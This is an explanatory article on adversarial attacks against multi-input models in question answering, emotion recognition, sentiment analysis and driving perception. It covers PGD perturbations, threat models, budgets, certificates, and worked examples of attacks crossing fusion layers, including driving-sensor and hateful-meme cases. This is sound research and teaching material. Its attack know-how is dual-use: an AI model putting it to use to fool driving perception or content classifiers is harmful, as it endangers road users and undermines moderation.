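# Adversarial robustness of multi-input models in visual question answering, emotion recognition and driving perception

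## What multi-input models do and how they are attacked

A multi-input model, called multimodal in most of the literature, produces one output from two or more kinds of data, such as a photograph and a typed question, a face and a voice, or a colour image and a depth image of the same road. Each kind of input is a modality, or stream, and fusion is the step where the model combines its streams.

Like other systems that learn from data, these models can fail when someone deliberately alters their input. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists well-known cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and models mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. Those cases involve only images. A model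 with several input streams gives an attacker more inputs to alter, but it also has more evidence to fall back on.

### Four tasks

In visual question answering (VQA), the input is an image and a question in ordinary language, and the output is a short answer. Given a photograph of a pizza and the question "How many slices of pizza are there?", the model should return a number. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the dataset that made the task popular, with about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. People word their answers differently, so ten workers answered each question, and a model's answer gets full marks if at least three workers gave exactly the same answer. About 89% of the answers are a single word, so an attacker usually needs to change only one word of output.

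An audiovisual emotion recognition model takes a short video of someone speaking and outputs one emotion label. For example, if an actor says "Kids are talking by the door" in an angry tone, the correct output is "angry". The sentence comes from RAVDESS, a set of recordings by 24 professional actors that Livingstone and Russo (2018) describe in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*. In the spoken part, the actors say only two sentences, both neutral in meaning, in eight tones, which *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli* lists as neutral, calm, happy, sad, angry, fearful, surprise and disgust. Because the words don't indicate the emotion, the model has to recognize it from the face and voice.

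Sentiment analysis from text, voice and face adds the transcript as a third stream and estimates how favourable the speaker's opinion is. *Tensor Fusion Network for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Zadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a reviewer who says "This movie is sick". The words alone are ambiguous, but a smile makes them praise, a frown makes them a complaint, and a smile with a loud voice makes them strong praise. The output is a score from −3 ("strongly negative") through 0 ("neutral") to +3 ("strongly positive"), using the labels in *Polarity and Intensity* (2018). Researchers still use this scale, for instance in *Segregate, Refine, Integrate* (2026).

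In freespace detection, a driving model takes a colour image of the road and a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance, and labels every pixel as drivable or not. The car uses the resulting map to plan its path. *SNE-RoadSeg* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely reused model for this task. The road images used in *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a method for proving robustness, measure 375 by 1,242 pixels, so each output has 465,750 labels. The effect of a successful attack can range from mislabelling a few stray pixels to marking the lane ahead as undrivable.

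### Early, intermediate and late fusion

A model can process the smiling reviewer's clip in three ways, depending on where it combines the streams. The definitions here match those in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of models for cancer analysis.

Early fusion joins the raw or lightly processed inputs before the main model processes them. It puts the numbers that encode the words, video frames and sound end to end in one list, and a single network computes the score from it. This works best when the streams line up, as a colour image and a depth image do pixel by pixel. Four words and several seconds of sound do not line up in any obvious way. In *Self-attention fusion for audiovisual emotion recognition with incomplete data*, Chumachenko, Iosifidis and Gabbouj (2022) consider early fusion unsuitable for data types that differ this much.

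With intermediate fusion, each stream passes through its own encoder, a network that condenses the input into a shorter list of numbers called features. Zadeh and colleagues reduce the words to 128 features, the face to 32 and the voice to 32. They append a constant 1 to each list and multiply together every combination of three entries, one from each list, which gives a block of 129 × 33 × 33, or 140,481, products. One of the products can therefore be large only when the word "sick" and a smile occur together, and the later layers can learn to treat that combination as praise. Because of the appended 1s, the block also contains each feature on its own and the product of each pair of features from different streams. Many designs are simpler. SNE-RoadSeg, for example, adds the features of its two encoders element by element.

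Late fusion runs a complete model on each stream and combines their predictions. Suppose the text model gives the reviewer's sentence a 0 because it is ambiguous, the face model gives +2 and the voice model gives +1. The average is +1. The smile raised the score but didn't affect how the text model processed "sick", because that model had already finished. Zadeh and colleagues object that late fusion cannot easily learn how one stream changes the meaning of another.

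For intermediate fusion, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the whole computation in three steps:

$$z_i = E_i(x_i), \qquad z = f_{\text{fuse}}(z_1, \dots, z_n), \qquad y = g(z)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input from stream $i$, $E_i$ is its encoder, $z_i$ is its list of features, and $g$ turns the fused features $z$ into the output $y$. A change to one input can affect the output only through that stream's features, and $f_{\text{fuse}}$ is the first step that combines them with features from the clean streams.

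Papers use these labels differently. Agrawal and colleagues describe their VQA model as "late fusion", although it multiplies image features by question features and then applies further layers, which makes it intermediate in the sense above. Chumachenko and colleagues also count a model as late if it combines features in its last layers. Comparing two robustness claims about "late fusion" therefore requires checking whether each model combines features or finished predictions.

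### Adversarial perturbations and how attackers find them

An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to an input to cause a model to err. The perturbation budget limits the size of the change. For images and sound, the attacker adds small numbers to the pixel values or the waveform. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) requires that a listener cannot tell the altered recording from the original, even though the model's output differs. A word cannot be changed by a small numeric amount, so attacks on text swap words or characters instead.

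In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) used both sorts of budget in their sentiment tests. In the video frames, the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8/256 of its range. In the text, the attacker could replace one word per sentence.

Within the budget, the attacker looks for the change that does the most harm. The measure of harm is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input. For a single-source attack, which alters one stream and leaves the others clean, Yang and colleagues state the objective as

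$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; L\big(f(x_i + \delta,\; x_{-i}),\; y\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_i$ is the attacked stream, $x_{-i}$ stands for all the clean ones, $y$ is the correct answer, $\delta$ is the change and $\epsilon$ is the budget. A joint attack gives each altered stream its own change and its own budget. Both versions are untargeted, in that any wrong answer will do. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, contrast this with a targeted attack, which aims at one particular outcome. An attacker who wants an angry clip to come out as "calm" lowers the loss measured against "calm" instead of raising the loss measured against "angry".

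For a large network, finding the exact maximum is out of reach in practice. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It begins at the clean input or at a random point within the budget. It then computes the gradient, which shows for every number in the input whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. Each number takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a step leaves the allowed region, a projection brings the input back to the nearest allowed point, and the cycle repeats. In symbols,

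$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where $x^t$ is the input after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient and $\Pi$ is the projection. Take a pixel with brightness 120, a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upward, the pixel goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128.

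The same procedure works on a multi-input model, except that it changes only the attacked stream. The gradient still depends on the clean streams because it passes back through the fusion step. The attack is white-box, since computing the gradient requires the model's parameters. A black-box attacker, who lacks them, has to query the model many times or prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers.

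Mądry and colleagues examined how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different perturbations, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that there might be an isolated, much more damaging perturbation that gradients do not lead to. Their evidence comes from single-input models and two datasets of small images, so it supports using PGD on fusion models but gives only a weak indication of how much PGD misses on them.

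### Empirical defences and certificates

An empirical defence is one that has held up against the attacks tried on it so far, but a new attack may still break it. Wang and colleagues point out that strong adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence, have broken most empirical defences. The exception they name is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked examples.

An attacker cannot test every possible change to an image. If each pixel value may move by up to 8 levels in either direction, it has 17 possible settings. Ten such values allow about two trillion combinations, and a real image has hundreds of thousands of values.

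A certificate replaces the search with a proof. It states that no attack within a given budget can change a given prediction. Wang and colleagues write this as

$$G(M) = G(M') \quad \text{for all } M' \in S(M, R)$$

where $G$ is the defended model, $M$ is the complete input with all its streams, $R$ lists the budget for each stream and $S(M, R)$ is the set of every altered input those budgets permit. The statement covers attacks that nobody has invented, so long as they respect $R$. It does not by itself make the prediction right: a model can have a certificate for "calm" on a clip of an angry speaker. Wang and colleagues therefore speak of a "certifiably stable" prediction when the label cannot change, and reserve "certifiably robust" for a label that is also correct. The proof is also silent about budgets of another kind. If $R$ counts how many pixels an attacker may rewrite, the certificate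 gives no assurance against a faint change to all of them.

For a given model and attack budget, accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under the attacks tried. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs whose predictions are both correct and proven safe within that budget. It may be too low because the proof method can fail to certify a safe prediction, while accuracy under the attacks tried may be too high because a better attack may exist. The gap between the two figures is often wide.

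### Extra inputs as protection and as exposure

Designers commonly expect additional inputs to make a model safer. If glare blinds the camera, the laser scanner still works, and Yang and colleagues observe that sensors that are not physically coupled seldom fail together. *SIFT-Graph* (2025), which proposes a defence for image models, argues that additional inputs can also help against deliberate attacks, because adversarial examples often exploit the fragility of one modality and complementary signals can compensate. Many defences rely on this idea. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), they use the redundancy between modalities and check that the inputs are consistent with each other.

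Kapoor and colleagues take the opposite view, that a multimodal model inherits the vulnerabilities of all its modalities. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that attacks of the same strength did very different amounts of damage depending on the modality, so an attacker gains by concentrating on the weakest one.

Yang and colleagues tested the expectation directly on models with three streams. Altering any one stream could make the model fail, even when the other two were clean. Under the same attack, a three-stream model did not reliably outperform a single-stream one. A model's response to glare is a poor guide to its response to PGD, because glare does not depend on what the model computes, whereas PGD picks the change to which the fused result is most sensitive. Redundant evidence helps only if the fusion step compares the streams and discounts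 the one that disagrees. A model trained only on clean data has little opportunity to learn this, because the streams in that data mostly agree.

The amount of redundancy also depends on the task. A kerb shows up in both the colour image and the depth image, and anger is usually present in both the face and the voice. VQA inputs overlap much less. Agrawal and colleagues told their workers to write questions that nobody could answer without the image, so a clean question contains little that could correct an altered picture. The transcript of the reviewer who calls a movie "sick" is similarly unhelpful. If an attacker makes the model classify the smile as a frown, the clean transcript fits the wrong answer as well as the right one.

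## Stating what the attacker may change

A claim that a model is robust means little without a description of the attacker, which researchers call a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a robustness claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If a VQA model is asked to count the slices in a photograph of a pizza, an attacker with no limits could replace the photograph with one of a dog.

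*GapAttack* (2026) concisely states its attacker's goal, limits and knowledge. The attack targets an encoder that several other models share. The goal is to push those models' outputs towards a meaning the attacker chose, while a person still perceives the original content. The attacker may change only the input, by a limited amount per value, and knows everything about the encoder but nothing about the models that use it. The attack's failure against some other encoder would therefore not contradict the paper's claim.

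### Streams, knowledge and setting

When a model takes several inputs, the statement has to name the streams the attacker can change, which depends on how people use the system. Someone who posts a meme controls both the picture and the words, whereas someone who plants a doctored photograph on a website controls only the picture, because another person will type the question. An attack can succeed by changing only some of the streams, as *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *SoundBreak* (2026) accordingly limits its attacker to the audio of models that also take video and text. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has full knowledge of the model and can alter every stream at once, which is sensible for a proof because the result also covers weaker attackers.

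The statement should also specify the stage at which the attacker makes the change. *Band Together* (2026), a study of recommender systems, alters the features computed from product images and descriptions instead of the raw files. This gives finer control, but an attacker who can only upload files may find no image that produces the required features. Feature-level results can therefore overstate the danger from such an attacker.

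The 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, classifies attackers by what they know about the model and places gray-box attackers between white-box and black-box ones. A gray-box attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data similar to the training set. Some black-box attackers see the model's confidence scores, while others see only its final label, which makes an attack harder to find. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends granting the attacker at least knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to query the model.

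Most testers begin with a white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that resists a white-box attacker also resists a black-box one under the same limits, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

The statement should also include the attacker's computing effort, which *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists among the attacker's capabilities. But computing effort is a poor measure of safety. *Obfuscated Gradients* describes two defences that are equally robust even though one takes an attacker one second to defeat and the other takes ten.

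Finally, the alteration may be digital or physical. A digital attacker edits the numbers that reach the model. A physical attacker changes something in the world, such as by putting stickers on a road sign, and NIST notes that the change must work across different distances, angles, lighting and cameras. One physical object can also alter two streams together. For example, a cardboard box on the road changes both the colour image and the depth image, and the attacker cannot choose the two changes separately.

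Yang and colleagues tested only digital attacks, as most studies of small perturbations do. Carlini and colleagues concede that limiting attackers to small perturbations matches real threats badly, but they still find the limit useful because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. However, a model that withstands tiny changes may still fail against realistic attacks.

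### Units of budget

A budget keeps the attack plausible, for example by making it hard to notice, and lets two teams test under the same conditions. The budget's unit depends on the input stream and the kind of change.

| Unit | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change per value ($\ell_\infty$) | How far any one pixel value or sound sample moves | How many values move |
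| Euclidean size ($\ell_2$) | The square root of the sum of squared changes | Whether the change is spread out or concentrated |
| Elements changed ($\ell_0$) | The number of pixels, video frames or audio frames altered | How far each one moves |
| Words replaced, or edit distance | The number of words or characters that differ | Whether the meaning survives |
| Point displacement | The distance each laser point moves, in metres | How many points move |
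| Patch area | The share of an image or surface that the patch covers | Everything inside the patch |

The first three units can all apply to one image, and they describe very different attacks. Take a colour image of 375 by 1,242 pixels with values from 0 to 1. It has 465,750 pixels and, with three colour values each, 1,397,250 values. Suppose the attacker moves every value by 8/255, a shift that is hard to see. The Euclidean size of the change is

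$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3 \times 465{,}750} \approx 37.1$$

Now suppose the attacker leaves the image alone except for 30 pixels, which may take any colour at all. Each of their 90 values moves by at most 1, so the Euclidean size is at most

$$\sqrt{3 \times 30} \approx 9.5$$

The second attack, which changes 30 pixels, is about a quarter the size of the first in Euclidean distance, but its largest change to a single value can be 32 times as big. The first attack, the faint shift, changes over 15,000 times as many pixels. A guarantee against shifts of 8/255 therefore does not cover the 30-pixel attack, which can change values by much more. A guarantee for 30 pixels does not cover the faint shift either, because the shift changes far more pixels.

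A Euclidean guarantee can cover some changes of both kinds, but covering all of them takes a much larger radius. A radius of 9.5 would cover the 30 pixels but a uniform shift of only about 2/255. Covering the full 8/255 would take a radius of 37.1, which would also cover any change to any 458 pixels.

Carlini and colleagues say that attackers must also keep to the distance measure stated in the defence's claim. Suppose a defence claims to resist changes of up to 1.5 in Euclidean distance. An attack that changes each value only slightly but exceeds that distance does not refute the claim, though it may show that the defence has little practical use.

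Adding budgets across streams makes even less sense. The sentiment tests by Yang and colleagues had limits of 8/256 on the image, one word on the text and 0.8 on the audio features, which add up to about 1.83. Storing the same images on a scale of 0 to 255 raises the image budget to about 8 and the sum to nearly 10, although the attack is identical.

Measuring changes to both inputs in the same unit doesn't solve this. The emotion clips that Wang and colleagues used have 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames, so eight frames are 7.4% of the video but 0.01% of the audio.

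### Joint attacks as a product of sets

Since budgets do not add, the limits have to stay separate. Wang and colleagues therefore build $S(M, R)$, the set of permitted inputs in their definition of a certificate, from one set per stream:

$$S(M, R) = S(m_1, r_1) \times S(m_2, r_2) \times \cdots \times S(m_T, r_T)$$

Here $m_i$ is the clean input from stream $i$, $r_i$ is the number of elements the attacker may alter in it, and $S(m_i, r_i)$ contains every version of that stream within the limit. The multiplication signs mean the attacker picks one version from each set, in any combination.

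Replacing the product with a single ball, meaning every input within one overall distance of the original, can change which attacks are allowed. Suppose the limits are eight video frames and eight audio frames. A pooled limit of 16 or more would let an attacker rewrite 16 video frames, which is forbidden under the threat model. Any lower pooled limit would exclude the permitted attack that rewrites eight of each.

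Euclidean budgets have the same problem. With limits of 3 on one stream and 4 on the other, the largest joint change has size 5, but a ball of radius 5 also contains a change of 5 to the first stream alone, which exceeds that stream's limit. Limits on the largest change per value are easier to combine, because dividing each stream by its own budget turns the separate limits into a single limit of 1 on every value. This rescaling does not help when another stream's budget is measured in words or frames. Wang and colleagues adapted a single-input proof method by pooling the streams into one list, and the adapted method certified less than one with separate limits.

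Some attacks shift the perturbation budget between modalities. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* gives more of it to the modalities that are easier to exploit. An attacker who can choose the split has more options than one with fixed limits for each modality, so a fair comparison requires knowing how much each modality received.

An attacker who may alter two streams can always leave one alone, so the strongest joint attack must do at least as much damage as the strongest attack on either stream. Any test can be checked against this rule. In *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) attacked ALBEF, a model that matches pictures with captions, by changing each pixel value by up to 2/255 and replacing one token (a word or piece of a word). In one set-up, where the model had to rank the right caption first, the attack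 succeeded 7.3% of the time on text alone, 59.2% on images alone and 66.4% on both.

A search can fail to find a successful attack even when the budget allows one. In another of their examples, the model judged whether a picture supports a sentence. Altering the image alone changed the verdict from "entailment" to "contradiction", but the attack failed when the researchers also altered the sentence without coordinating the two changes. *Band Together* describes a related conflict in recommender systems, where the gradients for images and text respond to different groups of users and point in different directions. A joint test therefore needs a search that coordinates changes across the streams.

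### Reporting the results

A usable report gives clean accuracy, accuracy under attack on each stream separately, and accuracy under joint attack, and it states the budget for each attack. Yang and colleagues provide most of this for a model that names the action in a kitchen video from images, motion and sound. On clean data, a version that concatenates the features got the verb right 59.0% of the time. Attacking the images, motion or sound alone reduced this to 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.1% respectively.

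The researchers also trained models without the attacked stream, and these models scored 55.8%, 50.0% and 53.9%. This comparison is worth copying because it shows that the two clean streams held enough information for a much better result, so the loss came from how the model used them. The researchers did not test joint attacks, so their figures don't show how the models would perform against an attacker who controls two streams.

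An attack success rate is unclear unless its denominator is stated. If a model labels 800 of 1,000 clips correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 600 of those, the success rate is 75% of the originally correct clips, or 60% of all clips. If the model still mislabels the other 200, its error rate under attack is 80%. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the model must label the original input correctly for the altered one to count as an adversarial example.

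The number of attempts also matters. If an attack has an independent 20% chance of success from each random starting point, ten tries give it an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such mismatches to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. A larger sample would not fix the comparison. *Physical AI* (2026) also warns against comparing success rates across different threat models or objectives.

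When testers run several attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as broken if any of them breaks it. If two attacks each break a different 40 inputs out of 100, the model has failed on 80, though reporting either attack alone would give 40. They also recommend plotting attack success against budget, since results at a single budget may make the model look more robust than it is.

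### How access changed the result for hateful memes

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020) varied the attacker's access but kept the task fixed. Their six models used a meme's picture and caption to classify it as hateful or not. The attacker tried to flip the label while keeping the original message understandable to people, and could change each pixel value by at most 0.1.

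The attacker's access mattered because the six models obtained their image features in two ways. The three grid-feature models trained their own image extractor. The three region-feature models used a public object detector unchanged, so anyone could download that part of the system. Except for the one marked with an asterisk, the rates below are shares of the memes that the model classified correctly before the attack.

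| What the attacker has | Success on images | Success on text |
|---|---|---|
| The full model | 98% (grid), 24% (region) | 25–30% |
| The training data | 44% (grid) | 16–19% |
| The public image extractor | 45%* (region) | not tested |
| Other public vision models | 12–17% | not tested |
| Nothing, so random changes only | 5–8% | 9–15% |

*Share of 483 memes that had a counterpart with the same text and the opposite label.

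The grid-feature models can look nearly defenceless or fairly safe depending on the row, so any description of their robustness should include the assumed access. The extractor result also shows how a reused component helps an attacker who lacks the rest of the model. The researchers started with a hateful meme and altered its picture until the detector's features resembled those of a harmless picture with the same caption.

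The full-access attack reached only 24%, even though an attacker with the full model also has the extractor and could run the attack that reached 45%. The two figures have different denominators, which accounts for an unknown part of the gap. The full-access attack was also weak. The detector discards overlapping boxes, which blocks gradients, and the researchers worked around this with a two-stage search. They describe 24% as a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve, so it is not evidence that region features are safer.

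Models with different kinds of fusion failed at similar rates when an attacker changed only the image or only the text. Their failure rates differed more when the attacker changed both. An attacker who had only the training data and changed both fooled one model on 73% of the memes it had originally got right, and another on 67%. The first model's clean accuracy was 58.8%, so the attack turned a right answer into a wrong one on about 43 of every 100 memes. The researchers built the image and text changes separately, so a coordinated attack might succeed more often.

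These classifiers were weak even before the attacks, and the exact percentages probably don't carry over to current models. The effect of the attacker's access is the more useful result, but testers still seldom measure gray-box access. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated in their 2026 survey of attacks on multimodal language models, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 assumed white-box, four assumed gray-box, and nine covered several levels.

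### Common errors and their signs

An attack budget is ambiguous without a pixel scale. A limit of 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but less than one level if they run from 0 to 255. When two teams run nominally the same attack and get very different success rates, the scale is worth checking first.

**One error is to set a budget that allows the right answer to change.** Replacing "slices" with "plates" in "How many slices of pizza are there?" changes only one word but creates a new question, so the model's new answer may be correct. In the meme study, the heaviest random text edits left no readable message, which broke the researchers' own rule that the meaning must survive. The researchers kept that test only as an upper bound on what text attacks could do. A budget has this error when people who see the altered input no longer agree with the original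 label.

A "white-box" test may use a standard attack that takes no account of the defence, so the attacker uses less knowledge than the statement claims. Carlini and colleagues suggest comparing this attack with attacks that use no gradients, attacks prepared on another model, and random noise, all of which should succeed less often than it does. If one of them succeeds more often, the defence has probably distorted the gradients without removing the harmful inputs.

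If doubling the number of steps raises an attack's success rate, the original search was too short and the reported accuracy is too high. If a joint attack does less damage than a single-source attack, this suggests that its search was also too short or that its changes work against each other.

Carlini and colleagues advise raising the perturbation budget until the attack always succeeds, because an attacker with no limits can replace the whole input. With several input streams, this reasoning holds only if the attacker controls all of them. A single-stream attack can level off well below 100% success when the clean streams still contain the answer. If a joint attack on every stream also levels off below 100%, the attack is flawed.

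## Tracing an attack on one input through fusion

When an attacker alters one stream, the others may still contain enough evidence for the right answer. Whether the model gives that answer depends largely on how its fusion step combines the streams. The damage differs between models that join features, average predictions or use attention, and small worked examples show why.

### Joined features

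Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, work through a simplified driving model that joins camera and laser features end to end. The camera encoder produces two features, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the laser encoder produces three, $b_1$ to $b_3$. The next layer computes three fused features, each a weighted sum of all five:

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{2} w_{i,j}\, a_j + \sum_{j=1}^{3} w_{i,2+j}\, b_j \qquad (i = 1, 2, 3)$$

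Now an attacker alters the picture so that $a_1$ becomes $a_1 + \Delta_1$. Nothing else changes, so

$$c'_i = c_i + w_{i,1}\,\Delta_1$$

Each fused feature shifts by its weight times the change in the attacked input's features. The attack leaves the laser features unchanged, so they cancel out of the difference and cannot shrink the error in this layer. They help only if they have already put the answer too far from the decision boundary for the error to push it across.

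Suppose the three weights on $a_1$ are 2, −1 and 0.1, and the attack lowers $a_1$ by 0.4. The fused features then change by −0.8, +0.4 and −0.04. Suppose also that the model reports a car whenever $c_1 - c_2$ is above zero. The attack lowers this difference by 1.2, so a clean value of 1.0 falls to −0.2 and the model no longer reports the car. If the clean value were 1.5, it would fall to 0.3 and the model would still report the car.

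Cheng and colleagues note one exception, which is that a change to $a_1$ doesn't affect the fusion layer's output if the layer uses only $a_2$. An error can also disappear in real networks because a nonlinear function usually follows each weighted sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. If the laser features make a sum strongly negative, a small change in the camera features leaves the function's output at zero. The derivation therefore shows that a camera-only attack can work, as the researchers later confirmed with patches on driving models, but it doesn't predict how often one will.

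An attacker also has to know which pixels to move. For the same small network, Cheng and colleagues derive how strongly the attacker's loss $L$ responds to a single pixel $x$. In compact form,

$$\frac{dL}{dx} = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{2} g_k\, w_{k,j}\, s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is how much camera feature $a_j$ changes with the pixel, $w_{k,j}$ is the weight that fusion gives $a_j$ in computing the fused feature $c_k$, and $g_k$ is how much the loss changes with $c_k$. The fusion weights multiply every term, so a stream the model relies on heavily tends to have larger gradients, which let an attacker change the loss more with a small perturbation. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* scores each modality's vulnerability by the size of such gradients.

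Other ways of joining features spread the error differently. The road model SNE-RoadSeg adds its two sets of features element by element, so a change to one image feature shifts one fused feature by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. The tensor fusion model for film reviews multiplies features from text, face and voice. If a face feature $f$ changes by $\Delta$, a product $t \cdot f \cdot v$ changes by $t \cdot v \cdot \Delta$, so the clean text and voice features scale the error up or down. They cannot remove it entirely, because the 1s appended to them also carry every face feature through unmultiplied. One altered face feature appears in 129 × 33, or 4,257, of the 140,481 products.

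### How later layers spread the error

After fusion, the error still has to travel through the rest of the network. Altinses and Schwung (2026), in *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning*, analysed how a change confined to a few inputs moves through two common kinds of layer. In a dense layer, where every output depends on every input, the change reaches all outputs. If the weights are independent and random, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_W^2$, the expected squared size of the change across $M$ outputs is

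$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert W\delta\rVert^2\big] = M\,\sigma_W^2\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

Each output receives an equal expected share of the change, so a concentrated fault becomes many small ones. A convolutional layer, the usual choice for images, computes each output from a small neighbourhood, so the change stays nearby. With a 3-by-3-pixel filter, one altered pixel reaches nine positions. After ten such layers, it can reach a 21-by-21-pixel square, which is still a small part of a road image.

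These results describe networks with random weights, as they are before training, and the researchers wanted to locate faulty industrial sensors. They show where an error can go. For its greatest possible size, Altinses and Schwung use a bound that also holds after training:

$$\lVert f(x) - f(y)\rVert \le \left(\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} K\,\lVert W_\ell\rVert\right)\lVert x - y\rVert$$

Here $\lVert W_\ell\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the weights of layer $\ell$ can stretch a change, and $K$ is the corresponding limit for the nonlinear function. If each of four layers can at most double a change, the network can multiply it by at most 16. Actual amplification is usually lower, because one layer may shrink the changes that the previous layer stretches most. Random sensor noise seldom lines up with the worst direction in every layer, whereas PGD searches for changes that nearly do.

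### Averaged predictions

In late fusion, the attacked stream contributes one finished score, so the damage depends on how far that score can move. Take three streams that each favour the right answer by 2, where a negative score favours a wrong answer. Their average is 2. An attack moves one stream to −5:

$$\frac{2 + 2 - 5}{3} \approx -0.33$$

The answer flips although two of the three streams are clean and correct. Now suppose the model limits every stream's score to between −2 and 2 before averaging:

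$$\frac{2 + 2 - 2}{3} \approx 0.67$$

The answer stays the same, and no attack on that stream could change it. Without the limit, the attacker only had to push the stream below −4, where it outweighs the two clean streams combined.

The limit protects an input only when the clean streams favour the right answer strongly enough. If two clean streams favour it by 0.5 each, an attacked stream at −2 still brings the average down to −0.33, which gives the wrong answer. With only two streams, such as a face and a voice, a clean score of 2 and an attacked score of −2 tie. The limit can also reduce accuracy on clean data. Scores of 6, −1.5 and −1.5 average to 1, which is correct, but limiting the 6 to 2 makes the average −0.33. A design that leaves out the attacked stream avoids some of these problems, provided it correctly identifies that stream.

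Some models convert each stream's score into a probability before averaging, which limits how far one stream can move the result even if nobody planned it. A score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −5 becomes 0.007. The average of 0.88, 0.88 and 0.007 is 0.59, so the right answer still wins. A tester therefore needs to know whether a late-fusion model averages raw scores or probabilities.

Many models also weight their streams unequally. Cheng and colleagues write that the effect of attacking one stream under late fusion depends heavily on these weights. They suggest that earlier laser-only attacks succeeded against Apollo, Baidu's driving software, because Apollo currently gives the laser results more weight. A disagreement between the two sensors might raise an alarm, but they point out that the alarm does not show which sensor is right.

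In early fusion, an attack on one input can cross into another stream before the main model runs. Some driving models, for example, convert camera pixels into 3D points and mix them with the points from a laser scanner. An attacker who alters the camera image therefore also alters the combined set of points, without touching the laser scanner.

### Attention

A model with attention calculates, for each input, how much weight to give each part. It splits its inputs into tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent a piece of sound, an area of a video frame or part of a word. It gives every token a score $s$ and converts the scores into weights that are proportional to $e^{s}$ and add up to 100%. It then combines the tokens' contents in those proportions.

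If a clip has $N_a$ audio tokens and $N_v$ video tokens with equal scores, and an attack raises every audio score by $s$, the video's share becomes

$$\frac{N_v}{N_v + N_a\, e^{s}}$$

If the video and audio tokens have equal scores and there are equal numbers of each, the video starts with 50% of the attention. Raising every audio score by 3 multiplies the audio's weight by $e^3$, or about 20, which cuts the video's share to about 5% even though the video and its scores are unchanged. With ten times as many video tokens as audio tokens, the same attack cuts the video's share from 91% to 33%.

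This shift can change an answer even if the audio's content gets no worse. Suppose the video scores the right answer at 2 and the audio scores it at −1. With equal shares, the combined score is 0.5 and the answer is right. After the attack, the score is 0.047 × 2 − 0.953 × 1, or about −0.86, and the answer is wrong. Limiting each stream to between −2 and 2, which corrected the averaged predictions, would not help here because both scores are already within that range.

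A single calculation like this is only a small part of a real model, which repeats it in dozens of layers and carries earlier features forward alongside the result. Experiments are needed to determine how much an attention shift matters in practice.

### An attack through the soundtrack

*SoundBreak*, the January 2026 study of audio-only attacks, contains the most detailed experiment of this kind. Its main target was VideoLLAMA2, which answers written questions about a video. The model encodes sound and pictures separately, turns both into tokens and feeds all the tokens into a language model with 28 layers.

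The attacker knows the model's parameters. The researchers trained a single ten-second perturbation, starting from a recording of bells, and added it to every soundtrack, repeating it for longer clips. An attacker could prepare such a sound once and reuse it, but an attack tailored to each clip would probably succeed more often within the same budget.

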